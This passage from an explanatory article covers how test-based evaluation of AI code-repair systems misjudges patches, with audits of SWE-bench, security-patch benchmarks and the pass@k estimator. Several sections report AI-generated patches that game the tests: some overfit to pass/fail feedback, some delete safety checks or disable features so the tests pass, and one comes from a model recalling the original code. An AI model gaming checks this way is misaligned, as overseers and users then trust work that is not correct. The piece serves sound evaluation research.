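|---|---|---|
| First patches that pass the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, fail the withheld tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Patches that pass after refinement, including the first ones | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, fail the withheld tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |
| Patches that pass only because of refinement | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, fail the withheld tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |

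The last two rows show that a patch that passed the generated test without revision was right most of the time, but one that passed only after revision was usually wrong. Part of this gap probably comes from the tasks, since a first patch is more likely to fail on a hard issue. Claude gained eight good patches from refinement, but the net gain was five, because one of the eight tasks had been solved before refinement and refinement broke two other working patches.

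In one Django task, a revised patch passes the generated test but fails the withheld one. The task is to display certain stored values in JSON instead of Python's notation. The patch converts values to JSON and shows an empty placeholder when the conversion fails. The generated test checks one simple value. The withheld test also includes a value that JSON can't represent, which should appear in Python's notation, but the patch shows the placeholder.

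The generated tests were themselves unreliable. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) reports that the best version of e-Otter++ wrote a test that failed before the developer's reference patch and passed after it for 63.0% of the 449 tasks. In the other cases, the test gave the wrong result on the buggy code, the patched code or both. Ahmed and colleagues didn't separate failures caused by a poor test from those caused by a narrow patch, so their percentages measure how far a pass on a generated test can be trusted, whatever caused the failures.

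Hiding the test's code doesn't prevent overfitting to the test. When Claude was told only whether the test had passed, 14 more patches passed it, but eight of those failed the withheld tests. A system that can try repeatedly can use the pass or fail result alone to guide its next attempts.

Ahmed and colleagues also showed the models the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests. Of the patches that then passed those tests, 13 of Claude's 223 and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 failed regression tests. These rates are much lower, as expected with accurate tests. But because the models had been given the fail-to-pass tests, the regression tests were the only separate check.

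Anyone publishing a score should therefore state whether the system saw the code of the scoring tests, only their results, or neither. Wu and colleagues add that a test written by the same model as the patch may be based on the same misreading of the issue. Such a test is still worth running, but passing it is weaker evidence than passing a test written by someone else.

### Security patches need two verdicts

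For a security vulnerability, the evaluator must check that the attack no longer works and that the program still functions correctly. Ordinary tests mostly cover only the program's normal functions, which is how GenProg's patch could remove libtiff's overflow check and still pass. An exploit test checks whether the attack still works by carrying it out. Like a fail-to-pass test, it fails on the vulnerable program and should pass on the repaired one.

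Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, applied both checks to Vul4J, a benchmark of Java vulnerabilities. A Gemini Flash model (the paper gives its version as both 2.0 and 3.0) wrote five patches for each of 64 vulnerabilities. One evaluation timed out, leaving 319 patches:

| Attack blocked? | Program's own tests pass? | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 79 | 24.8% |
| no | yes | 33 | 10.3% |
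| yes | no | 1 | 0.3% |
| no | no | 164 | 51.4% |
| did not compile | did not compile | 42 | 13.2% |

An evaluator using only the program's own tests would have accepted 112 patches, 33 of which (29%) left the program open to attack. The problem was worst for vulnerabilities involving permissions, where 35% of all patches passed those tests but didn't stop the attack. For faulty input validation, 95% of the 40 patches compiled, but none fixed the vulnerability.

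The exploit test alone would have accepted 80 patches, only one too many. The ordinary tests are still needed because a system could block most attacks by disabling the feature under attack, much as GenProg deleted features, and only tests of normal use would catch this.

The 51.4% of patches that failed both checks may be better than they sound, because one failed test is enough to fail the second check. The median patch passed 99.9% as many tests as the developer's repair, so dozens of the patches counted as breaking the program failed only a tiny fraction of its tests. Evaluators should also keep the exploit test out of the ordinary suite, because otherwise a patch that leaves the vulnerability open fails both checks for the same reason.

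Low scores also occur outside Vul4J. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran exploit and functionality tests on patches for 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. The best of the models and agents they tried repaired 53, or 23.0%. Stronger models have appeared since both studies, so the rates are out of date, but the reason for running both kinds of test still holds.

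### Build environments, unstable tests and run time

Building an environment where old code still installs usually takes more effort than any other step, and it must be done before the first test can run. Jimenez and colleagues did this by hand for each release of each project. They kept 2,294 of 11,407 candidate tasks, those that installed, ran and had usable tests. Wei and colleagues collected 1,000 vulnerabilities but provide a working environment for only the 230 they tested, and Al-Maamari could reproduce 64 of Vul4J's 79 vulnerabilities. The remaining tasks may not be typical, because software that is hard to build gets excluded.

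Language models can now do some of this work cheaply. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes agents that write the installation and test scripts for a task. With the small model GPT-4.1-mini, they produced valid tasks from 269 of 671 issues, at an average cost of $0.045 each. Someone still has to check why a test failed before the reference patch was applied. If the test crashed because it calls a function that only the reference patch introduces, a good patch that gives the function another name will fail too. *SWE-Factory* warns that such tasks make models look weaker than they are, and Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose logs showed signs of this problem.

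Flaky tests can pass on one run and fail on the next, even though the code is the same. The result might depend on the clock, the network or the order in which the tests run. Rare failures add up when every test must pass. Suppose a task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests, and each fails by accident once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others. A correct patch then passes all 52 with probability 0.999⁵², or about 95%, so the evaluator wrongly rejects it about one time in 20. Running the reference patch several times first will expose many flaky tests. Al-Maamari at least confirmed that all 64 developer repairs compiled and passed in the environment used for the model's patches.

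Run time depends on the number of candidate patches and the size of the project. *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (Liu, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2020) cites figures for PraPR, a tool that saves time by not recompiling the source code. PraPR checked about 2,800 patches per bug in JFreeChart, in under three minutes on average, and nearly 30,000 per bug in the Closure compiler, in about 50 minutes. An evaluator can save time by stopping at the first failed test, which doesn't change the verdict but leaves an incomplete record of what the patch broke.

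Time limits can also affect the score. Liu, Bissyandé and colleagues compared two laptops and found that compiling and testing the same Defects4J programs took significantly longer on one of them. A patch that finishes in time on one machine may therefore time out on another. They also note that the repair tool ACS had been evaluated with a limit of 30 minutes per bug and SimFix with a limit of five hours, so a comparison of how many bugs each repaired would partly reflect the different limits.

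## Checking the tests' verdicts

Tests can make both false acceptances, as the thin suite did with candidate D, and false rejections. Suppose a system submits one patch for each of 500 tasks, and 300 of the patches are correct:

| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong patches | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 310 | 190 | 500 |

The reported score is 310 out of 500, or 62%, while the true share of correct patches is 60%. The two figures are close only because the errors nearly cancel out. The tests gave the wrong result for 70 patches, and with a different mix of errors the same system could have scored much higher or lower. To correct the score, an evaluator subtracts the 40 patches that were wrongly accepted and adds the 30 that were wrongly rejected, which gives 310 − 40 + 30 = 300.

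The 40 false acceptances make up 20% of the wrong patches and 13% of the passing patches, and they add 8 percentage points to the score. These figures are easy to confuse. Most audits start from patches that passed, so they can estimate the 13% but miss all 30 good patches that failed. The examples here assume one patch per task, since a system with more attempts has more chances of a false acceptance.

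### Running the developers' whole test suite

The simplest check on a SWE-bench verdict is to run the rest of the project's tests, which the benchmark's script skips. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, did this for three systems on SWE-bench Verified. They counted a candidate patch as failing if any test passed with the reference patch but not with the candidate. They reran such tests 20 times with the reference patch to exclude flaky ones, and ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on trailing spaces.

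| System | Plausible patches | Failed the whole suite | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| Learn-by-Interact | 301 | 23 | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 53.0% | 49.2% |
| All three | 877 | 68 | 58.5% | 53.9% |

The 68 patches, 7.8% of the total, broke something the developers already had a test for. One changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data in an old format. It passed the tests in the files the script ran but failed an existing test of the function that decodes the same data.

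These false acceptances are the hardest to dispute because the project's own tests expose them. An evaluator can find them without writing new tests, but has to run the tests for longer and filter out some irrelevant ones.

### Comparing the candidate with the reference

Comparison testing, which researchers usually call differential testing, runs the candidate and the reference on the same inputs and looks for different results. In the bounds check, candidate D and the reference give different results for the input `index = size + 1`. The reference supplies the expected answer, so nobody has to work it out. If the reference is right, every wrong patch must give a different result on some input, but that input can be hard to find in a large project.

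Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to search for such differences. For each candidate, it works as follows:

1. It skips the candidate if it is identical to the reference apart from comments.
2. It runs the existing tests on both versions and records the chain of function calls from each test to the changed code.
3. It picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that reach the changed code in the fewest steps.
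4. It asks a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for ten test files per function. Each should pass with one patch and fail with the other. The model gets up to two rounds to repair files that don't work.
5. It runs each remaining test 20 times on both versions. It keeps a test that passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 plausible patches (29.6%), and 215 of those 260 had passed the developers' whole suite. On 133 of the patches, PatchDiff found differences for 56, while two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none. Both generators mostly failed to produce working tests for these projects, so a patch may hardly have been tested even if a generator like this finds no difference.

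A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches concerns SymPy, a library for algebra. When automatic simplification was off, SymPy rejected ordinary points with the message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The patch disabled the check whenever simplification was off, which removed the false alarm but also let through points that do have imaginary coordinates. The developer's patch corrected the check itself.

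Two of the four good patches differed from the reference only because the developer had also changed something unrelated to the issue. The other two differed only on invalid inputs, for which the program has no defined behaviour.

The uncertain cases are those where the issue leaves a detail open. In the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure to a file caused an error because the figure's canvas can't be saved. The candidate patch leaves the canvas empty when the figure is loaded again, which is a common solution, while the developer's patch keeps the canvas accessible. The issue doesn't specify what should happen to the canvas after loading, so there is no requirement to judge the candidate by.

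If the 77 patches are typical, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' suite although PatchDiff had found no difference, which brings the total to about 97, or 11% of the 877. By this estimate, which Wang and colleagues use, wrong patches add 6.4 points to the systems' average score. The estimate counts every uncertain patch as right, and it would rise to about 31% if they were all counted as wrong.

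*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the 29.6% of plausible patches that differ as the share that are incorrect, although Wang and colleagues confirmed an error in only 22 of the 77 they inspected. An evaluator who uses comparison testing should report how many patches differ, and how many of those a reviewer found wrong, found right or could not judge.

### Adding tests that wrong patches fail

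Comparison testing judges one patch at a time. The alternative is to strengthen a benchmark's tests once and use them for every system. EvalPlus did this in 2023 for HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. It multiplied the number of tests by about 80, and models' pass rates fell by 15–20%. Those models are long out of date, but later projects have applied the same idea to whole repositories.

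UTBoost, from 2025, uses a language model to write more tests for SWE-bench tasks. According to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), it exposed 345 wrong patches that the original tests had accepted. Yu, Cao and colleagues also ran UTBoost's tests on newer systems, the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 105 of these systems' 11,041 passing patches, and all 105 were in 10 of the 500 tasks.

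Adding more tests can't correct a result that the evaluation script misreads from its log. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping each test's name and result along with the log, so that an evaluator can tell whether a test ran and passed, was skipped, or had its result misread.

SWE-ABS looks for gaps in the tests more deliberately than UTBoost. GPT-5 first writes tests from the issue, the reference patch and the developer's tests, and rewrites any that seem to depend on details of the reference patch. The tool then finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and prompts GPT-5 for tests to cover any that no test has run. In a second stage, GPT-5 writes altered versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each version behaves the same as the reference. If the new tests accept a version that behaves differently, GPT-5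 adds a test to reject it. If they reject an equivalent version, GPT-5 loosens them.

The resulting tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, or 19.8%. At least one patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks. The 30 systems' scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The coding agent TRAE fell from first place, with 78.8%, to fifth, with 62.2%.

In one task, Django must give another program a database password through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test uses only a password that is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The added test also uses other types, such as an integer.

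How much the scores fall depends partly on which model writes the tests. On a sample of 50 tasks, Yu and colleagues used the open model GLM-4.7 instead of GPT-5 to write them. The tests from both models exposed faulty patches in 31 tasks, but scores fell by an average of 15.9 points with GLM-4.7 and 19.4 with GPT-5.

PROBE, the tool Li and colleagues present in *Probe to Generate*, also starts from altered versions of the reference patch. In 77% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least one altered version passed all the original tests. This figure measures how much room the tests leave for errors, not how many accepted patches are wrong, because no system had submitted the altered versions.

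PROBE then adds a test only if the reference patch passes it, an altered version of the patch fails it, and a rewritten version with the same behaviour still passes it. This produced 1,014 tests for 211 tasks and lowered the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2–9.0%. The effect is probably smaller partly because the conditions are stricter and partly because fewer tasks received new tests.

### Stronger tests for security patches

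The usual standard for a vulnerability patch is that it must block the known attack and pass the program's existing tests. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this standard on 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects. They ran three repair systems, each with two models and five attempts per vulnerability. Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 met the standard, but 1,250 of those (42.3%) failed the tests that the developers had added along with their own fixes.

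The attack and the developers' new test often use the same input but check different things. For example, calling PHP's `range` function with the number 9.9 and the text "0" crashed PHP. The attack shows only whether PHP crashes. The developers' test checks that the function returns a list of ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, because the function is supposed to accept a mixture of numbers and text. One generated patch prevented the crash by rejecting the mixture with an error message. This patch met the usual standard even though it disabled a documented feature.

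Yu and colleagues compared all 1,250 rejected patches with the developers' fixes. They attributed 680 failures to a violation of the project's specification and 515 to a misdiagnosis of the bug's cause. The patches in the second group often suppressed the crash where it appeared. The other 55 patches followed the specification but were poorly written.

Some of the 1,250 may still be acceptable. The researchers classified a patch as misdiagnosing the cause whenever it changed a different function from the one the developer changed, but good repairs sometimes change a different function. Several projects' tests also compare the program's exact output, including error messages, so a patch that handles the bad input safely but produces a differently worded message would fail.

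The stronger tests also let some bad patches through. Of the 1,702 patches that passed them, 172 got around a safety check instead of fixing the fault, for example by deleting the check or by reserving far more memory than the program needed.

### Proving the patch against a specification

A formal specification states the required behaviour for every permitted input, in a language precise enough for a computer to check a proof. A program called a verifier checks whether the code meets it. For the bounds check, the specification could be that for all integers `index` and `size` with `size` ≥ 0, the check is true exactly when `index` ≥ `size`. Candidates A, B and C satisfy this, but D fails when `index` is `size + 1`. A proof shows only that the code meets the specification, so if the specification covered only the case `index = size`, a verifier would accept D as well.

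In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built specifications and proofs for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Verifying an entire repository would be impractical, so they modeled only the code that the patch changes. For each unchanged function that this code calls, they assumed the properties the code relies on and tested those assumptions on many inputs. Language models wrote most of this material. To guard against mistakes, they required that the fixed code pass verification and the buggy code fail it, and had other models search for counterexamples.

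In the first run, Claude Opus 4.8 had no specification, and its patches passed the tests for 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, a language model then tried to write a test that the reference patch passes and Claude's patch fails. Counting only the patches for which it found no such test lowers the pass rate to 58.2% of the 500 tasks.

The paper describes the 26.8-point difference as a share of the passing patches, but it is a share of all 500 tasks. The audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or about 31.5%.

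That result came from comparison testing rather than proof, so the 134 patches are those that behave differently from the reference. Ma and colleagues treat each difference as evidence of an error. Some of these patches are surely wrong, but others may differ only in details that the issue leaves open, as with Matplotlib's canvas.

In a later experiment, Claude received the finished specification before writing its patch, and it passed the tests for 94.0–96.2% of the tasks, depending on the verifier. Requiring a proof as well lowered the score only slightly, to 93.6–95.0%. Claude then had to verify a version of its code in the verifier's language, and language models had to agree that this version matched the patch.

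For comparison, Claude received the requirements in structured English. Its patches passed the tests for 97.8% of the tasks, but only 80.0% passed an audit. Ma and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap between passing tests and being correct. But the comparison isn't quite even, because a verifier accepts any behaviour the specification allows, while the audit rejects a patch for any detected difference from the reference. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference in checking methods.

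Writing its own specification did not improve Claude's test scores, which were 83.8–85.6%. When Claude wrote specifications from the issue and the code alone, only 56% passed review. Most of the failures covered only part of the behaviour the issue required. SWE-Proof avoids this problem by building its specifications with access to the reference patch and the tests, which an evaluator has but a developer facing a new bug doesn't.

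### Why the audits' rates differ

The audits that start from passing patches give very different figures:

| Audit | Extra check | Passing patches | Rejected or different | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Developers' whole suite | 877 | 68 | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Comparison with the reference | 877 | 260 | 29.6% |
| UTBoost, in *SWE-ABS* | Added tests | 11,041 | 105 | 1.0% |
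| *SWE-ABS* | Added tests | 11,041 | 2,184 | 19.8% |
| *SWE-Proof* | Comparison with the reference | 425 | 134 | 31.5% |
| *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* | Developers' new tests | 2,952 | 1,250 | 42.3% |

The figure for security patches is the highest largely because the first round of tests was the weakest. SWE-bench already runs the tests that developers add with their fix, so the 42.3% is weak evidence about SWE-bench scores. The next-highest rates come from comparisons with the reference, which also flag harmless differences. UTBoost and SWE-ABS examined the same patches, and SWE-ABS rejected about 20 times as many as UTBoost, so a low rate may only reflect weak added tests.

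Wu and colleagues don't combine rates like these into one estimate because the studies chose and judged patches differently. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to subtract a fixed 20% from a published score. The correction also depends on the system. In the SWE-ABS study, the leading system lost 16.6 points and the runner-up lost 12.0, which put the runner-up first.

### Tests that reject good patches

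A test makes a false rejection when it requires something that the task doesn't. OpenAI looked for such tests in 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
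|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has the first fault. The issue is a request to show type information in diagrams. The developer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test of its behaviour can run.

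A SymPy task has the second fault. The developer's pull request fixed three issues, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Tests like these can reward a model for remembering the original code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

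The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI sampled, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure, so faulty tasks should be far more common in the sample than among the other 362. The figure is also a share of tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the tests reject good patches. A narrow test might reject nearly every good patch for one task and only a few for another.

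If OpenAI's reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty, even if the 362 tasks outside the sample have no faults. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed, which is below this minimum.

OpenAI later examined SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The filter may have missed others. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

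Audits that add tests can themselves cause false rejections. Yu and colleagues found that the tests SWE-ABS had generated for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference patch. These faults were in the added tests, so they don't show how strict the original ones were. The researchers corrected them before counting 2,184 rejected patches. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the count to 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches, so about a quarter of the rejections depend on those corrections.

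Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured both errors in tests written by AI agents. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and labelled each as right or wrong according to the benchmark's official tests. Here are the average results for three of the agents:

| Model writing the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
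| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests caught the most wrong patches but rejected half of the right ones. If tests with these error rates were run on 100 patches that had passed the old tests, 80 of them right, they would reject about 40 right patches and 18 wrong ones. Only 42 patches would still be accepted, and most of the rejected ones would be right. A large drop in scores after adding tests therefore does not by itself show that the old tests were weak.

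The official labels also contain errors, which may explain some of these disagreements. In a task from the web server Caddy, a generated test required an error message for an empty setting and so rejected a good patch. The same test accepted a patch that the official tests reject for putting addresses in a different order. Neither requirement appears in the issue.

Before relying on added tests, an evaluator should try them on several good patches that differ from the reference. Reading a sample of the patches that failed the original tests is also useful, since any false rejections will be among them.

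### Human judgement

Most of these audits eventually rely on a person to decide whether a patch is right. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, tested how consistently people decide. They had 35 professional developers judge 189 patches from eight older repair tools, with five developers per patch. The developers saw the original developer's fix, the source code and the failing tests, and answered whether the patch was equivalent to that fix or said they didn't know.

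All five reviewers agreed on 118 of the 189 patches (62%), calling 95 wrong and 23 right. On another 37, everyone who gave a definite answer agreed. A majority judged 152 patches wrong and 35 right, which left two without a majority verdict. A single reviewer's verdict on a difficult patch is therefore fairly uncertain, but five reviewers can usually reach a majority verdict.

Some developers disagreed with the majority by mistake. Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had disagreed and asked them to look again, without telling them that their answers differed from the majority's. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to match the majority.

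Researchers who build repair tools often judge the patches themselves. Their labels matched the majority's for 166 of the 187 patches, or 89%. But the majority rejected 10 of the 43 patches that the researchers had labelled correct, nearly a quarter, and accepted only two that they had labelled incorrect. When a paper reports correct patches on its authors' judgement alone, readers should see whether the patches are available for others to check.

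Le and colleagues also compared the developers' verdicts with the results of two automatic test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop. Of the 152 patches that the majority of developers considered wrong, DiffTGen exposed 27, Randoop exposed 31, and the two together exposed 51. Neither flagged a patch that the majority considered right, so failing a generated test was good evidence against a patch. Passing was weak evidence for a patch, because the generators missed most of the wrong ones.

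Reviewers' verdicts also depend on what they are asked. The 35 developers judged whether a patch was equivalent to the reference, and a good alternative repair might not be. Wang and colleagues asked whether a patch met the requirements in the issue, which left two-thirds of their cases undecided. Their verdicts also come mainly from one author, who consulted a second when in doubt.

### Whether maintainers would merge the patch

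A project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, want code that works correctly, is readable and fits the rest of the project. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers review 296 AI-generated patches for three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure allows for inconsistency in their decisions.

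A maintainer may reject a working patch over its style, so the 50% rejection rate isn't the tests' false-acceptance rate. But many of the rejected patches had functional errors and didn't fix the underlying problem, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may differ for current systems. The agents also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would. METR therefore doesn't present the result as a basic limit on what the agents can do. But the result does show that a SWE-bench score of 60% doesn't mean a project could merge the system's patches unchanged for 60% of its issues.

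## Computing Top@1, Top@5 and pass@k

After applying an acceptance rule to each candidate patch, the evaluator combines the verdicts into a score, usually Top@k or pass@k. Top@k covers the first k entries of one ranked list, while pass@k covers k independent attempts in no particular order.

### One ranked list or k separate draws

For a single task, Top@k is either 0 or 1, while pass@k is a probability. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

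pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The first section's example used a model with invented probabilities. Greedy decoding returned the buggy line, which scores 0, while a beam of two put the repaired line first, for a Top@1 of 1. Independent samples contain the repair 27% of the time, so if no other output is a repair, pass@1 is 0.27 and pass@5 is 1 − 0.73⁵, or about 0.79. The same model therefore scores 0, 1 or 0.27 for one try at the same task, depending on the decoding method.

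Top@1 depends on how a model's samples are ranked, while pass@1 does not. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of ranking with Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions. With one sample per problem, it solved 37.7% of HumanEval. When they drew 100 samples per problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. The second figure is a Top@1 score and includes the benefit of the ranking rule. In a similar test with the original Codex, ranking by total instead of average log-probability sometimes did slightly worse than picking a sample at random.

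### Near-copies in a beam-search list

Beam search keeps the most probable partial outputs, which often share most of their text. Suppose a model has to write a bounds check and then an error message. With probability 0.6 it writes the wrong check, followed by one of five equally likely messages. With probability 0.4 it writes the right check, followed by one of ten equally likely messages. Each full output then has a probability of 0.12 if its check is wrong and 0.04 if its check is right.

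If every message starts with a different word, a beam of five returns the wrong check five times, each with a different message, so Top@5 is 0 under any tests that ignore the wording. Five independent samples would include the right check at least once with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, about 0.92.

The effect is smaller when the task leaves little room for variety. *FLAME* (Joshi, Ebenezer and colleagues, 2023) presented a small model for spreadsheet formulas and compared four ways of generating its candidate repairs for broken Excel formulas. A candidate counted as correct if it matched the expected formula, ignoring spaces and capitalization.

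| Method | Top@1 | Top@5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Beam search in two groups, for more variety | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Sampling from the tokens that make up most of the probability | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Sampling from a fixed number of the likeliest tokens | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.19 |

The last method gained the most from four extra candidates, which would be expected if its candidates were more varied. But both forms of beam search still scored higher at Top@1 and Top@5. Beam search looks for the most probable outputs, which suits a short formula with only one accepted text.

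Sampling did better than ordinary beam search on a more open-ended task, completing a formula from its first quarter. It got the structure right within five candidates for 14–15% of the formulas, compared with 10% for beam search. When the model was given the first 90% of the formula, beam search was ahead again. Joshi and colleagues attribute sampling's advantage on short beginnings to its more varied results.

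### Scoring the five-candidate example

For the bounds check in the first section, exact match could reject a good first patch and the thin test suite could accept a bad one. The table adds pass@1 for the same five candidates, listed in the order B, D, A, C, E or with D moved to the front:

| Acceptance rule | Accepted | Top@1 with B first | Top@1 with D first | Top@5 | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
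| Exact match | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Thin test suite | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Correct by the algebra | A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The pass@1 column gives the share of the five patches that were accepted, which estimates pass@1 assuming the patches were drawn independently. The order of the patches doesn't affect this estimate. Top@5 is 1 in every row, so for this task it doesn't distinguish between rankings or acceptance rules.

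### From SPoC to the Codex paper

The idea behind pass@k comes from work on translating pseudocode, a plain-language description of each line of a program, into C++. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) used beam search to produce up to 100 candidate translations of each line. It combined these into whole programs and tried the programs from most to least probable. It submitted the first one that passed public tests, and the attempt counted as a success only if that program also passed hidden tests.

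Kulal and colleagues called their measure "success rate at B", where B is the number of programs the system may try. With up to 100 tries, their best method succeeded on 44.7% of the test programs, compared with about 25% for the most probable translation alone.

This measure is closer to Top@k than to modern pass@k, because the system tries programs in a fixed order. It is also stricter than both, because the system must choose one program before the hidden tests run. A fixed list can also run out of useful candidates. In one of the two test sets, 44.8% of the programs had at least one line for which none of the 100 candidate translations worked, so even an unlimited budget could not have raised the success rate above 55.2%. Independent draws have no such ceiling, since pass@k approaches 1 as k grows for any task with p above zero.

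Two years later, Chen and colleagues credited the SPoC paper with pass@k. In their description, the method draws k samples per problem, counts the problem as solved if any sample passes, and reports the share of problems solved. Because k draws give only a 0 or a 1 for each problem, the score is noisy, so they drew 200 samples per problem and used all of them to estimate the same quantity for k up to 100. For HumanEval's 164 problems, this means running 32,800 programs for each model and setting.

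### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

Suppose a system makes n = 10 independent attempts at a task and the tests accept c = 3 of them. The evaluator wants to know how likely it is that five attempts would include a success. Scoring only the first five would waste half the data, and the result would depend on which five came first. The estimator avoids this by averaging over every possible group of five:

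1. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.
2. A group fails only if all five of its members come from the seven failures, and there are C(7, 5) = 21 such groups.
3. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

For any n, c and k, the same steps give

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

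With k = 1, this is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of attempts accepted.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k. Each group contains five independent attempts, so its score of 0 or 1 equals the true pass@5 on average, and so does the mean over all 252 groups. The groups share members, which affects how noisy the estimate is but not its average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, present the estimator as an average over groups drawn without replacement.

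The formula needs at least k attempts, so three attempts are too few to estimate pass@5. If fewer than k attempts fail, every group of k contains a success and the estimate is 1. If no attempt succeeds, the estimate is 0 for every k, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that the true probability may still be above zero. For example, a system with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, although its true pass@5 is 0.41.

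With 200 attempts and k = 100, C(n, k) has 59 digits, which can cause numerical errors. Chen and colleagues therefore published a short program that multiplies small factors instead. An equivalent form is

1 − (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) · … · (1 − k/n)

For the example, the factors are 3/8, 4/9 and 1/2. Their product is 1/12, which again gives 0.917.

### Why the simpler formula is biased

The formula 1 − (1 − p)⁵ is correct for the true p, but 3/10 is only an estimate of p. Substituting 3/10 gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 instead of 0.917.

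Using the estimate amounts to drawing five attempts from the ten with replacement, so the same failure can come up more than once. After one failure, the chance of another is still 7/10, whereas without replacement it falls to 6/9. Counting a repeated draw of the same failure as a new attempt makes failure look too likely.

Suppose the true p really is 0.3, so that the true pass@5 is 0.832. An evaluator who makes ten attempts won't always see three successes:

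| Accepted attempts | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate | Simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 1 | 0.990 or more |
| Average | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

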